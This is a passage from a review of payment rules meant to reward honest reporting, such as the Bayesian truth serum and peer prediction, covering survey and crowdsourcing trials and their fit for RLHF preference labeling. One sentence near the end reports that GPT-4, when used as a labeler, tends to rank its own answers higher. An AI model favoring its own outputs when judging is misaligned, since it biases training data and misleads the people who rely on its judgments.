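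Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, expected BTS to make people admit more undesirable attitudes, and found the reverse. In this second registered report, 877 people from six English-speaking countries said how far they agreed with ten statements, such as that some groups of people are simply inferior or that doctors spend too much time on sickly older people. Everyone also forecast other people's answers. One group received flat pay. People in the other two received the honesty assurance and, for each of the survey's two parts, a 50 pence bonus if they scored in the top half. One of these two groups got its first bonus before the second part began, because Neville and Williams thought early payment might build trust.

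Total agreement could range from 10 to 50 points. The flat-pay group averaged 25.0, the BTS group 23.1 and the group with the early bonus 22.9. The BTS group scored about a third of a standard deviation below the flat-pay group (d = -0.36), and the early bonus made no further difference. Neville and Williams had planned to test only for an increase, so the decrease is an exploratory result, but it is too large to attribute to chance.

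They consider two explanations. The assurance may have backfired and made people less honest, because those who knew that researchers would score their answers may have given the ones they thought the researchers wanted. Or people may have thought harder and rejected statements that others accept by reflex. For instance, agreeing that younger people are usually more productive at work may be the conventional answer in a young, educated sample rather than the embarrassing one. Response times offer the second explanation little support, since only one of the two BTS groups took longer than the flat-pay group, and only in the first part. The survey had no independent measure of anyone's attitudes, so it can't show which explanation is right.

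Before this study appeared, Lehmann had concluded that the assurance improves reports slightly but robustly. That conclusion still fits the trials in which participants could earn money by lying. The two registered reports give little reason to expect an improvement when participants receive flat pay for their opinions and have no financial reason to lie.

### Is the assurance itself a demand effect?

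An honesty assurance is a demand characteristic because participants learn from it what the researchers hope to see. This is harmless if they respond by saying what they think, but not if they try to guess which answers an algorithm will rate as honest, as participants in the study by Neville and Williams may have done.

Asking for honesty does not have the same effect as the assurance. Weaver and Prelec asked their comparison groups to be honest too, and those groups still claimed more made-up items. In a fourth experiment, they compared BTS with a signed oath to tell the truth. All 70 participants earned 15 cents for each item they claimed to recognize. The oath group claimed 52 percent of the made-up items, and the BTS group claimed 21 percent. But the BTS group also saw its scores and earnings after every item, while the oath group earned a flat 10 cents per item. The gap could come from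 the assurance, the payments or both.

Their fifth experiment concerned the wish to look generous. The 114 participants voted on whether to donate $4 each to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency. In a binding vote, 44 percent were in favor, compared with 76 percent in a hypothetical one. When the hypothetical vote included the assurance, the share was 47 percent, or 50 percent among people who had first practiced on the recognition survey. People seem to have taken the assurance to mean that the researchers valued honesty more than generosity. However, the groups averaged fewer than 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a fair amount of remaining exaggeration.

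An earlier trial with students, by Barrage and Lee in 2010, had a weaker result. Lehmann reports that 40 percent voted for a real donation, 81 percent for a hypothetical one and 66 percent for a hypothetical one with the assurance. Telling students beforehand that people tend to exaggerate in hypothetical votes worked just as well without any scoring, so the scoring formula is probably not what changed the votes. The assurance worked only on women and on students without experience of such experiments.

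To learn whether the payments matter, researchers have to let participants see them or leave out the assurance. Weaver and Prelec did both in their third experiment. They told 27 people only that their earnings would depend on their own answers and those of earlier participants, without mentioning honesty or asking for forecasts. After each answer, participants saw what it had earned. Over the whole survey, they claimed 19 percent of the made-up items, compared with 24 percent on flat pay and 13 percent under BTS in the second experiment. Their false claims became rarer as the survey went on, and in the last quarter they claimed significantly fewer made-up items than the earlier flat-pay group had.

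So people can learn from BTS payments without being told that honesty pays. This is the clearest evidence of its kind, but it comes from 27 people and a comparison group from a different experiment. Weaver and Prelec also fixed the payments in advance, using the final scores from the second experiment, so each item in effect had an answer key supplied by earlier, mostly honest people. Because the participants' own reports could not change the scores, the experiment did not test whether a group that learns from live BTS scores will settle on honesty or on something else.

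In the second experiment, which did use live scores, the share of false claims fell by about 18 percentage points over the survey among people who had both BTS and the reward for claims. They had all read the same assurance at the start, so the decline probably came from the payments they saw. The group with BTS but no reward showed no such decline, perhaps because it made few false claims to begin with.

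Frank and colleagues also tried to separate the payments from the assurance by showing some participants the scores. In addition to the dice trial, they ran one in which 1,904 people named their own price, from 10 cents to $1, for taking a quiz on US state capitals. Fewer people asked for the full dollar in either BTS group than in the comparison group. In the group that could see the scores, a new cluster of people asked for 80 cents. These participants saw the score for each price before they chose, so they could pick a price that scored well, although Frank and colleagues regard the cluster as a further improvement. Weaver and Prelec avoided this problem by showing payments only after each answer.

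Researchers can also avoid relying on an assurance by explaining the rule. Zawojska and Krawczyk did this in 2022 with choice-matching, in which people who give the same answer share the results of a second task. They asked Warsaw residents what they would pay for new solar panels and, as the second task, how much of a 1,000 zloty budget they would give to reforestation. Lehmann reports that the choice-matching group offered more for the panels than a comparison group without the incentive, but that nobody knew their true willingness to pay. The method also requires people to expect the two answers to be related. Only 54 percent of residents thought that people who would pay more for solar panels would also give more to reforestation, and 25 percent thought the opposite. The choice-matching group also reported understanding the survey less well than the comparison group did.

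A cleaner trial would vary the assurance and the payment rule separately. One group would receive both, one would hear the assurance but receive bonuses by lottery, one would receive BTS payments after each answer without any assurance, and one would receive neither. None of these trials included all four groups. Lehmann also suggests testing whether the wording itself affects behavior by giving two groups different but equally correct explanations of the same rule.

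Many of these trials paid bonuses only to the top-scoring third or half of participants, whereas the theory assumes that pay rises with every point. Such bonuses can reward gambling on a very high score, and Lehmann considers this distortion serious enough to undermine the case for honesty altogether. Participants who did not know the formula could hardly have exploited it, but the bonuses made the assurance that honesty pays best even less certain to be true.

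### Accuracy on tasks with a known answer

Trials in which the researchers know the right answer are closer to annotation. In *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) hired workers in an online labor market to classify the content of a website and compared many social and financial incentives. BTS was one of the two most effective. The schemes that worked asked people to think about their peers' responses and tied payment to the result, while most others had weak effects. Accuracy varied considerably with the difficulty of the task, and workers in India did significantly worse than workers in the United States under every scheme.

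Shaw and colleagues could not tell from this how much of the improvement came from the payment. Thinking about other people's answers might itself help, by making a worker consider alternatives to her first impression. Results from Schoenegger and Verheyen's forecasting group gave this idea little support for opinions, because the group's answers differed from the flat-pay group's on one question out of seven.

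In *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (2014), Faltings, Pu and colleagues tested whether peer-based bonuses could correct a bias that many workers share. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to count the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd. The correct number was 34. Some workers also read that earlier images had contained 60 devices on average, which would let them guess a plausible number without counting.

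They tried five payment schemes, each meant to pay about 5 cents. Under the simplest peer-based bonus, a worker earned 1 cent plus 4 cents for coming within one of another worker's count. The peer truth serum, which pays more for matches on rarer answers, took a simplified form here. A match near the number in the hint paid a bonus of 1 cent and a match anywhere else paid 6 cents. For BTS, they used the same text as Shaw and colleagues. The table shows how far the average count in each group was from 34:

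| | No hint | Hint of 60 | Hint of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | 1.1 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| Bonus for a "reasonable" count | 2.3 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| Bonus for matching a peer | 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Peer truth serum | not tested | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| BTS | 7.2 | 11.7 | 8.2 |

With the misleading hint, the peer truth serum reduced the error by about 85 percent compared with flat pay. Its advantage over the plain matching bonus was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Workers do not seem to have simply inferred that 60 was wrong from the higher reward for counts far from it. When the hint was correct, the same kind of payment favored counts away from the truth, and workers still did no worse than under the other schemes.

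The exact size of the improvement is doubtful, because Faltings and colleagues did not assign workers to the schemes at random. They offered one scheme at a time, in two batches of 50 tasks, so that workers would not notice the experiment. When they repeated the flat-pay condition at 1 cent instead of 5, the error with the misleading hint fell from 5.6 to 2.8. Lower pay is unlikely to make people count better, so the difference may reflect who was working at the time. The peer truth serum reduced the error by about 70 percent relative to 2.8. Without a hint, the 1-cent group had an error of only 0.15, lower than any group that had a bonus.

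BTS produced the worst counts in two of the three columns and the second worst in the other, although it had been among the best schemes in the study by Shaw and colleagues. Confusion is a likely reason. About 29 percent of workers under BTS found the task difficult, compared with 9 percent under the other schemes, and 78 percent found the instructions clear, compared with 95 percent. A crowd worker earning 5 cents may not try to understand a second question about how others will answer.

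The peer truth serum in this trial also depended on knowing the bias in advance. Faltings and colleagues had planted the hint themselves, so they knew which matching answers should earn a smaller bonus. A company that doesn't know which shortcut its annotators take cannot adjust bonuses this way. The researchers suggest estimating the bias from answers to similar tasks, as later versions of the rule do.

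Rewarding agreement alone may be enough when no answer is much more common than the others. Faltings and colleagues describe a 2013 trial by Huang and Fu in which workers counted the nouns in a list of 30 English words, a task where they could gain little by guessing the usual answer. A bonus for agreeing with one randomly chosen worker improved accuracy more than a bonus for matching the correct answer did.

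Radanovic and colleagues used the peer truth serum with students who graded each other's work in a real course. Lehmann reports a small but significant improvement in grading quality among students who had learned the rule's basic features. Timko and colleagues found a similar result in 2023 with online workers who answered questions about themselves. The researchers checked comprehension in both trials, but Lehmann doubts that participants understood the rule itself. The improvement might again come from participants knowing that someone will compare their answers.

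A class also has fewer tasks than a crowdsourcing platform, which makes it harder to estimate how common each grade is. For small batches, Radanovic and colleagues designed a version that draws one report from each task and pays nothing for an answer that does not appear in the sample. In the running example, an honest flag earns 1.0 times the scaling factor α on average in a very large batch. This falls to 0.87 times α with ten tasks and 0.20 times α with two, because some samples contain no flags. Students can also gain more easily from merging neighboring grades when there are few tasks.

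### Effort

Few trials have measured effort directly. Lehmann describes the clearest hint from surveys, a 2022 experiment by Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic that asked people about their health, well-being and language skills. The answers of people who received the assurance and BTS pay did not differ from those of people on flat pay. When the researchers preselected an answer, both groups chose it more often, but the BTS group did so slightly less. Leaving a preselected answer in place takes no thought, so the BTS group may have been a little more attentive.

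Forecasting questions allow a better test, because people can look things up. In 2021, Karger and colleagues gave 1,284 people on Prolific ten forecasting tasks. One group received flat pay, another earned more for forecasts closer to the actual outcome, and a third earned more for forecasts closer to those of "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of prediction. The researchers explained the incentives through examples. Both bonuses made forecasts significantly more accurate than flat pay did, and their effects did not differ significantly. People whose bonus depended on the superforecasters' forecasts spent as much time on the questions and consulted as many sources as those whose bonus depended on the outcome.

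Lehmann considers these results promising but notes that the participants were not predicting each other. The superforecasters were better informed and had their own reasons to be accurate, so their forecasts served as a slightly noisy answer key. The participants also could not have colluded with them.

Mandal and colleagues had less success in 2020. They divided Mechanical Turk workers into four groups with different versions of a peer-based reward, and again compared the workers' forecasts with those of tournament forecasters who had earned money for accuracy. The groups did not differ significantly, and all did worse on average than random guessing. No payment rule will make participants accurate about a subject they know nothing about and cannot easily look up, so the trial provides little evidence about which rule is better.

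The best evidence that peer-based pay can increase effort comes from an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee. Participants saw two boxes of blue and yellow marbles and had to say which was the "true" box. They knew the total number of marbles of each color, but little about how the colors were divided between the boxes. They could learn more by drawing a marble from the true box, but only after completing an extra unpaid task. One group received flat pay, one bet on the correct answer, and one traded in a version of Baillon's Bayesian market, where earnings depend on other people's answers.

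The group that bet on the correct answer did the most extra tasks, followed by the market group, and both did significantly more than the group on flat pay. The researchers explained the payments in full but did not tell participants that honesty was best, so such an assurance cannot explain the difference. In Lehmann's reconstruction of the data, people who did more of the extra tasks also chose the correct box more often. Unlike the players in the trick-or-treat experiment, these participants had to make an effort to get their signal, as annotators do. But they had no easier cue to use instead, as an annotator might use the length of a chatbot's answer.

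## Payment rules for comparisons and rankings, 2024 to 2026

Preference labels are comparisons, which fit the multi-task rules poorly. Those rules use other tasks to measure chance agreement, so *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* assumes that tasks differ only in the signals people receive. But one pair of chatbot answers can differ from another in ways that annotators notice immediately.

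Suppose one chatbot is much stronger than another and annotators recognize its style. The probabilities are the same as in the running example, with "the strong chatbot's answer is better" in place of "acceptable". An annotator who prefers the weak chatbot's answer expects her peer to agree with probability 0.40. The requester lists answers in random order, so on any other comparison her peer clicks the same button as she does half the time. Under the rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh, she expects to earn 0.40 - 0.50 = -0.10 if she reports honestly and 0.60 - 0.50 = 0.10 if she lies. The deduction is now the same whatever she reports, so the rule works like output agreement and has the same flaw.

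Mandal, Leifer and colleagues (2016), in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks*, encountered this problem on an online maps platform, where users answer questions as different as whether a restaurant is noisy and whether it serves wine. In their example with three unlike questions, honest users lose about 0.08 points per question on average under a simple extension of Correlated Agreement, while a user who always gives the same answer gains about 0.15 when paired with an honest peer. They address this by working out, separately for each question, which pairs of reports are more common than answers to the other questions would suggest. The requester must then know how answers to each question are distributed or collect enough answers to estimate it, and two or three judgments per comparison are too few. The guarantee also assumes that people use the same strategy for every question, although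 they can tell the questions apart.

Comparisons of answers to the same prompt are related. If most people prefer X to Y and Y to Z, they probably prefer X to Z too. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases its payment rule on this relationship.

### Rewarding reports that fit together

Suppose a chatbot has written three answers, X, Y and Z, to the same prompt. Alice compares X with Y, Bob compares Z with Y, and Chad compares Z with X. To pay Alice, the requester scores her choice against Bob's and Chad's. She gains a point if she and Bob both prefer Y or both reject it, and loses a point otherwise. She also loses a point if she prefers X and Chad prefers Z, or if she prefers Y and Chad prefers X, and gains a point otherwise.

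This is the bonus and penalty of Dasgupta and Ghosh, except that the penalty comes from a related comparison instead of an unrelated task. Alice's answer affects her total only when Bob and Chad together place Z between X and Y. If Bob prefers Z to Y and Chad prefers X to Z, their reports imply that X is better than Y. Alice then earns 2 points if she prefers X and loses 2 if she prefers Y, because preferring Y makes the three reports circular (X over Z, Z over Y, Y over X). If Bob and Chad place Z above both X and Y or below both, she earns 0 whichever she prefers.

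Suppose all six orders of the three answers are equally likely. Annotators correctly rank two neighbors in the true order 70 percent of the time, and the best and worst answers 90 percent of the time. If Alice prefers X to Y, she can work out the following:

| True order, best first | Alice's belief | Chance that Bob prefers Z to Y | Chance that Chad prefers Z to X |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Z, Y | 30% | 70% | 30% |
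| X, Y, Z | 23% | 30% | 10% |
| Z, X, Y | 23% | 90% | 70% |
| Y, X, Z | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Z, Y, X | 10% | 70% | 90% |
| Y, Z, X | 3% | 30% | 70% |
| Weighted average | | 58% | 42% |

If Alice reports honestly, Bob agrees with probability 0.58 and Chad with probability 0.42. She therefore expects 2 × (0.58 - 0.42) = 0.32 points for honesty and -0.32 for reversing her report. If she doesn't read the answers, she expects zero.

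If reading is worth 50 cents, a point has to be worth a little over $1.56. To avoid negative payments, the requester can add 2 points whenever Bob and Chad place Z in the middle. Alice's report doesn't affect this, so her incentive stays the same. She then receives either 4 points or nothing, averaging about $1.81 per comparison.

No two annotators have to judge the same pair, and each can judge just one. But for every pair, other annotators must compare both answers with a third. Chen, Feng and Yu show that a requester can always arrange this with at most six times as many comparisons as planned. The extra cost is small if the requester wants all three pairs compared anyway. A company that collects only two answers per prompt would have to generate a third and pay for two more comparisons.

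### Strong stochastic transitivity

The rule assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if people prefer X to Y more than half the time, and Y to Z more than half the time, they prefer X to Z more often than they prefer X to Y or Y to Z. The example satisfies this, since 90 percent is more than 70. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies it too, and would put the figure for the best and worst answers at 84 percent. Bradley-Terry also requires a single score for each answer to determine everyone's preferences, which *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls a strong assumption. Chen, Feng and Yu do not need the Bradley-Terry formula, but they assume that it makes no difference which annotator judges a pair, and that annotators have no reason to favor either answer before reading.

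To see why honesty pays, suppose X really is better than Y. Wherever Z stands, people are then more likely to prefer Z to Y than to prefer Z to X:

- If Z is the best of the three, it beats both, but it beats Y more often because Y is further away.
- If Z is in the middle, it usually beats Y and usually loses to X.
- If Z is the worst, it usually loses to both, but it loses to X more often.

So if X is better than Y, Bob is more likely than Chad to prefer Z. If Y is better, the reverse is true by the same argument. Before Alice reads the answers, these two cases balance out. Once she finds that she prefers X, X is more likely to be the better answer, so she should expect Bob to agree with her more often than Chad does. She should also expect this if she prefers Y.

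Under this property, which Chen, Feng and Yu call uniform dominance, Bob is more likely than Chad to share Alice's signal, whatever it is. The proof relies only on this property. If Bob and Chad are honest, Alice does best to be honest too. If everyone ignores their signals in the same way, Bob and Chad are equally likely to match her, so she earns zero on average. Among equilibria in which everyone follows the same plan, only the one where they all reverse their reports pays as much as honesty. Chen, Feng and Yu also proved that no other payment works for every case of uniform dominance, apart from versions that change the scale or add amounts that depend on Bob's and Chad's reports.

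A weaker form of transitivity is not enough to ensure that honest reports earn more. In a counterexample from the same paper, people rank neighboring answers correctly 90 percent of the time but rank the best and worst answers correctly only 60 percent of the time. X still usually beats Z, but Bob agrees with Alice's honest report with probability 0.45, while Chad agrees with it with probability 0.55. Alice expects to lose 0.21 points by reporting honestly and to gain 0.21 by reversing her report.

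The rule fails in the counterexample because it penalizes circles of preferences, which three honest people produce 33 percent of the time and three people tossing coins produce only 25 percent of the time. Milder violations of strong transitivity do less harm. Suppose X and Y are the same text except for a wrong date in Y, and Z has a different style. People might prefer X to Y 95 percent of the time, Y to Z 55 percent and X to Z 65 percent. This violates strong transitivity because 65 is less than 95, but honest reports form a circle only about 20 percent of the time. If the requester assigns the pairs at random, honest annotators still earn 0.14 points on average.

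### What a taste for long answers earns

Shared cues are a more serious problem. Suppose Alice, Bob and Chad each choose the longer text without reading either one, and the order of the lengths is random. Their reports never form a circle. The person who compared the longest answer with the shortest earns 2 points and the other two earn nothing, so each annotator's expected payment is 2/3 of a point, about twice what honest annotators earn.

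Honest annotators earn less because they make mistakes. In the example, their reports form a circle 13 percent of the time, and each annotator then loses 2 points. The rest of the time, one of the three earns 2 points. The average per annotator is 0.87 × 2/3 - 0.13 × 2 = 0.32 points. No set of reports can average more than 2/3, so no plan can earn more than following a cue that everyone reads identically.

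If length is unrelated to quality, a lone honest annotator among annotators who judge by length earns zero on average, as does a lone annotator who judges by length among honest ones. In a mixed group, even when reading takes no effort, honest annotators earn more than those who judge by length only if over 68 percent of the group is honest. If reading takes effort and the requester pays twice the minimum, the honest share must exceed 84 percent.

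This is consistent with the theorem, which compares plans that depend only on an annotator's own signal, meaning her opinion of the two answers after careful reading. The model assumes she cannot consult anything else, such as the answers' length. If length were the signal, the same argument would show that the rule encourages annotators to report length accurately.

Annotators may not need a cue. If the answers carry fixed labels, everyone can prefer the label that comes first alphabetically, which also pays 2/3 on average. The theorem does not cover this plan either, because the plan requires people with different pairs to behave differently. Chen, Feng and Yu concede that such plans might pay more than honesty but think they would take complex coordination. Using alphabetical order takes very little coordination, so a requester who uses the rule should shuffle the answers and give each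 annotator different labels.

### Sushi rankings and music listeners

Chen, Feng and Yu tested the rule on a Japanese dataset in which 5,000 people each ranked ten kinds of sushi. To limit differences in taste, they selected 249 women aged 30 to 49 who had grown up mostly in Kanto or Shizuoka and had spent more than five minutes on the task. For each woman, they made 100 random draws of three kinds of sushi and two peers, took the three comparisons for each draw from the existing rankings, and averaged her payments.

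The majority's preferences were transitive for every set of three kinds of sushi, but strongly transitive for only 69 percent of the sets. The women's rankings nevertheless earned 0.137 points on average, and 76 percent of the women had a positive average. When the researchers replaced everyone's comparisons with coin tosses, only about half the women had a positive average. Replacing just one woman's comparisons with coin tosses also lowered her pay.

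The careful selection was unnecessary. Across all 5,000 people, the average was 0.138, and 78.5 percent had a positive average. In the smaller groups the researchers tried, this share ranged from 70 percent (23 women from Hokuriku) to 84 percent (146 women and girls under 30).

These figures mean that roughly a fifth to a quarter of people did not gain by reporting their real tastes. Reversing every comparison changes the sign of the payment, so anyone with a negative average would have earned more by reporting the opposite of their real tastes. Some of them were unlucky in the draws, but others probably had unusual tastes. The average incentive was less than half of the 0.32 in the example, so a requester would have to pay more than twice as much per point to match it.

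Uniform dominance can also arise among friends, who tend to share opinions. Chen, Feng and Yu therefore proposed a version of the rule for yes-or-no questions that rewards a person for agreeing with a friend and penalizes her for agreeing with a stranger. This version can fail in a tightly knit network, where two strangers with many friends in common may agree more often than two friends do.

They tried this version on 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm, taking as each user's signal whether a given artist was among the 50 she listened to most:

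| Artist | Share who listen | Average payment | Users with a positive average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lady Gaga | 32% | 0.37 | 76% |
| Britney Spears | 28% | 0.42 | 83% |
| Rihanna | 26% | 0.42 | 83% |
| The Beatles | 25% | 0.14 | 69% |
| Katy Perry | 25% | 0.36 | 80% |

When reports about Lady Gaga were random, the average payment was near zero and half the users had a positive average. The rule did well for her even though the model behind its proof assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally likely, which was not the case here. It did worse for less popular artists. The weak result for the Beatles suggests that their listeners are more evenly spread among groups of friends, so friendship is less useful for predicting who likes them.

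### Paying for agreement between rankings

Annotators often rank more than two answers at once. In 2026, Chen and colleagues, now including Grant Schoenebeck, proposed a simple payment for this case in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*. For each pair of answers, the annotator gains a point if her peer ranked the two in the same order and loses one if he ranked them in the opposite order. Her score is therefore the total number of pairs minus twice the Kendall tau distance, which is the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently.

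This is output agreement applied to pairs. Matching failed in the running example because flags were rare. It works here because nobody has reason to favor either answer in advance, so the chance that a peer prefers a given one starts at 50 percent. Even slight evidence for one answer then makes it more likely than not that a careful peer prefers it too. With the probabilities in the example of answers X, Y and Z, a peer who compares the same pair agrees with Alice 66 percent of the time.

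The formal assumption is stochastic order consistency. It compares an annotator's impressions of all the answers with the same impressions after two of them are swapped. The version that puts those two answers in their true order must be more likely, whatever she thinks of the rest. The prior must also treat all the answers alike. Standard ranking models meet these conditions, including the Thurstone model, in which an impression is the true quality plus a normally distributed error. Annotators may differ in accuracy, which the 2024 rule does not allow. Their impressions may also be much finer than a ranking can express, a situation in which Frongillo and colleagues found that ordinary matching can unravel.

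The assumption fails when very large errors are too common. Suppose an annotator knows that one answer has quality 2 and the other has quality 0, but not which is which, and her impressions of them are 7 and 6. Her errors are 5 and 6 if the first answer is better, and 7 and 4 if the second is. The first case is more likely if errors are normally distributed, but the second is more likely if they follow the Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values. With Cauchy errors, she should conclude that the second answer is probably better, even though it impressed her less, and expect a well-informed peer to say so. Chen and colleagues proved that whenever the assumption fails in this way, there is a case in which no fixed rule that sensibly scores her ranking against a peer's makes honesty an equilibrium.

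Real annotators may also err in the same direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found systematic, directional inconsistency in two RLHF datasets. For 18.6 percent of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. The data were harm ratings, not rankings, so they do not test order consistency directly, but they give reason to doubt the standard models' assumption that errors cancel out.

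### Why every step toward honesty helps

Under order consistency, if an annotator's peers are honest, honesty gives her the best chance of reaching any given score. This property is called stochastic dominance, and it is the stronger guarantee that Zhang and colleagues sought.

The proof starts from a dishonest ranking and repeatedly swaps two neighboring answers that are out of order according to the annotator's own impressions, until the ranking is honest. Each swap changes only one comparison because the two answers are neighbors. Each peer is more likely to agree with the corrected order than with the old one, so a gain of any size is at least as likely as an equal loss. Chen and colleagues show that this still holds when the rest of the score is taken into account, so every swap improves the annotator's chances of reaching any target score.

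A small case shows the effect. Suppose two annotators rank three answers, and each additional pair in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely. This is an instance of the Mallows model, and each annotator gets the whole order right 38 percent of the time. If her peer is honest, an annotator's chances are as follows:

| Her report | Scores 3 | Scores at least 1 | Scores at least -1 | Average score |
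|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 24% | 62% | 89% | 0.50 |
| Top two swapped | 19% | 56% | 86% | 0.24 |
| Reversed | 11% | 38% | 76% | -0.50 |

The method also works when annotators only sort answers into tiers of fixed size or pick a fixed number of favorites. When they pick favorites, it amounts to enforced agreement, Zhang and colleagues' rule that fixes the number of flags in advance. If there are too many answers for one person to rank, each annotator can rank some of them. The requester then scores her against one randomly chosen peer, using only the pairs of answers that both ranked. Adding up scores from several peers who ranked different sets of answers can break the stronger guarantee. Unlike the 2024 rule, this one always needs two people to judge the same pair.

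### Shuffling the answers

The dominance result assumes that an annotator's peers are honest. If all annotators instead agree to rank the answers alphabetically, each scores 3 in the small case, the highest possible score. Chen and colleagues propose to prevent this by showing each annotator the answers in a different random order, and for RLHF they also suggest rephrasing the answers. Annotators then have no common list to coordinate on. If they can tell the answers apart only by their impressions of quality, universal honesty pays more than any other combination of strategies except everyone reversing their rankings, which pays the same.

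But shuffling does not hide length, so annotators who rank the answers from longest to shortest also score 3 every time, compared with an average of 0.50 for honest work. Chen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that annotators cannot coordinate on an external ordering, and they list such cues among the method's main limitations. Their example is a reviewer who ranks papers by the authors' institutions. Rephrasing chatbot answers might even out their length and formatting, but annotators would then no longer be judging the chatbot's original text.

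### Simulated annotators and real rankings

Chen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 25 annotators, 30 items and 600 trials for each of two models, Thurstone and Mallows. In both, honest annotators were more likely to reach any given payment than either a single annotator who submitted a random ranking or annotators in a group where everyone submitted one. Honesty also paid better than subtler misreports, including a fixed ranking and an honest ranking with 15 random swaps of neighboring items. The ranking with swaps came closest to matching honesty. These results mainly confirm the theorem, since both models satisfy its assumptions.

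The researchers returned to the sushi rankings, drawing 25 people at a time. People's actual rankings usually earned more than random ones, but no longer at every payment level. The average payment fell steadily as the researchers scrambled one person's ranking with up to 45 random swaps of adjacent items.

They also measured how sensitive each rule was to the quality of a person's work. As the number of items grew, the Kendall tau rule was the most sensitive of the methods they tried, which included the 2024 rule, enforced agreement and Kong's determinant rule. The 2024 rule uses only a few comparisons at a time, so a method that scores complete rankings has more information.

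In all the sushi and Last.fm tests, the researchers treated existing data as honest reports and created the misreports themselves. Nobody was paid under either rule, so nobody had a reason to look for a shortcut. The random rankings and coin tosses simulate annotators who misreport independently, but annotators would earn the most under either rule by all following the same cue. A trial with paid annotators would have to give them answers that differ visibly in length or style, and check whether their rankings increasingly follow those features as they learn what earns more.

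## Whether peer-based pay suits RLHF labeling

Companies that collect preference labels already compare annotators with one another, but mainly to select labels and annotators, not to set pay. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA gathered 40,476 comparisons of chatbot answers from more than 6,400 annotators. Two labeling companies, Scale AI and Translated, recruited the annotators. Those who judged code needed work experience in software engineering, and those who judged science and mathematics needed a relevant degree.

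Three to five annotators independently rated each comparison on a six-step scale, from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They were allowed to search the internet but not to use a chatbot.

NVIDIA kept the three labels that agreed most for each comparison, and dropped the comparison if even those were far apart. The remaining labels had a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment and quality control as well as the filtering, but filtering alone can raise measured agreement a lot. Suppose that annotators only had to pick one of two answers, and that 70 percent of people preferred the first. At least three of any five labels must be the same, so the three that were kept would always agree. They would favor the first answer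 in 84 percent of such comparisons.

*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports an agreement rate of 76 percent for annotators whom OpenAI had screened for agreement, and 63 percent for annotators at Anthropic. Random choices between two options would agree 50 percent of the time. A rate of 63 percent could equally mean that annotators share one opinion about each comparison but click the wrong answer a quarter of the time, or that they make no mistakes and their tastes split three to one. Peer-based pay suits the first situation much better than the second.

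### How companies check annotators

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) contrasts two projects from 2022. OpenAI tested how often applicants agreed with its researchers and tended to reject those who agreed less than 75 percent of the time. Anthropic chose workers mainly for the sophistication of their conversations with the chatbot, without screening for agreement, and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

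Some projects discard disputed items instead. The *Omni-Reward* dataset (2025), labeled by a small group of PhD students, excludes the 15 percent of samples on which the annotators could not agree. *How Humans Help LLMs*, by Liu and colleagues, describes expert review as the industry standard and reports that bonuses for passing a quality check are common.

None of these accounts mentions a laboratory or labeling company that pays annotators by peer prediction or a truth serum. *How Humans Help LLMs* lists the payment schemes of Miller and colleagues and of Dasgupta and Ghosh among the methods of quality control, but names no company that uses them. A company might use them without saying so publicly. One annotator who spoke to the news site bianet for *Humans in the machine* withheld her name because her contract had confidentiality clauses.

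AI models have taken over part of the labeling. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model ranks the answers. Coyne notes that in early studies this roughly matched or beat human feedback on benchmarks and cost much less. But Wang and colleagues warn that GPT-4, which labeled some earlier datasets, tends to rank its own answers higher. They also observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists. It is unclear how much of the labeling people still do at leading laboratories.

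Labeling work is also changing. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language article about the data company Mercor, follows a pseudonymous writer, Katya. On her first project, several hundred people wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what makes an answer good. Payment rules that compare clicks can't score such lists. On her next project, she graded real conversations on specific points, such as how well the chatbot had followed instructions. Careful people are more likely to agree on a narrow question like this than on which answer they prefer, so peer-based pay may suit this kind of grading better.

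### Labels, forecasts and paychecks

NVIDIA's three to five labels per comparison are enough for several of the rules. Output agreement needs two annotators per item, the robust Bayesian truth serum needs three, and choice-matching needs four forecasters for a two-way choice. A company that buys only one label per comparison would have to at least double its labeling bill.

NVIDIA's six-step scale is more of a problem. The robust truth serum for questions with several possible answers needs the self-predicting condition, which can easily fail when neighboring steps differ only in degree. How annotators use the scale may also depend on who trained them. Scale AI's annotators mostly called one answer "better", while Translated's more often called it "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, though Translated's annotators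 may also have had easier prompts, on which the answers differed less. If training is the reason, payments based on exact matches would partly reward annotators for having been trained the same way.

The extra time a second question takes is probably a smaller obstacle. NVIDIA's annotators already write a justification of 10 to 50 words, which is likely to take longer than forecasting a percentage. Getting annotators to understand the task may be harder. Workers in the counting trial by Faltings and colleagues found the task difficult much more often under BTS than under the other schemes. Specialists with degrees may cope better than crowd workers who earn 5 cents a task.

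Annotators would have to wait longer for their pay. The woman who spoke to bianet had enjoyed watching her wages add up in real time. Under peer-based pay, she could not see what a label had earned until someone else had judged the same item. Her client later cut the time allowed for each task, and workers lost their pay for tasks that ran over. Workers treated this way have little reason to believe a promise that honesty will earn the most.

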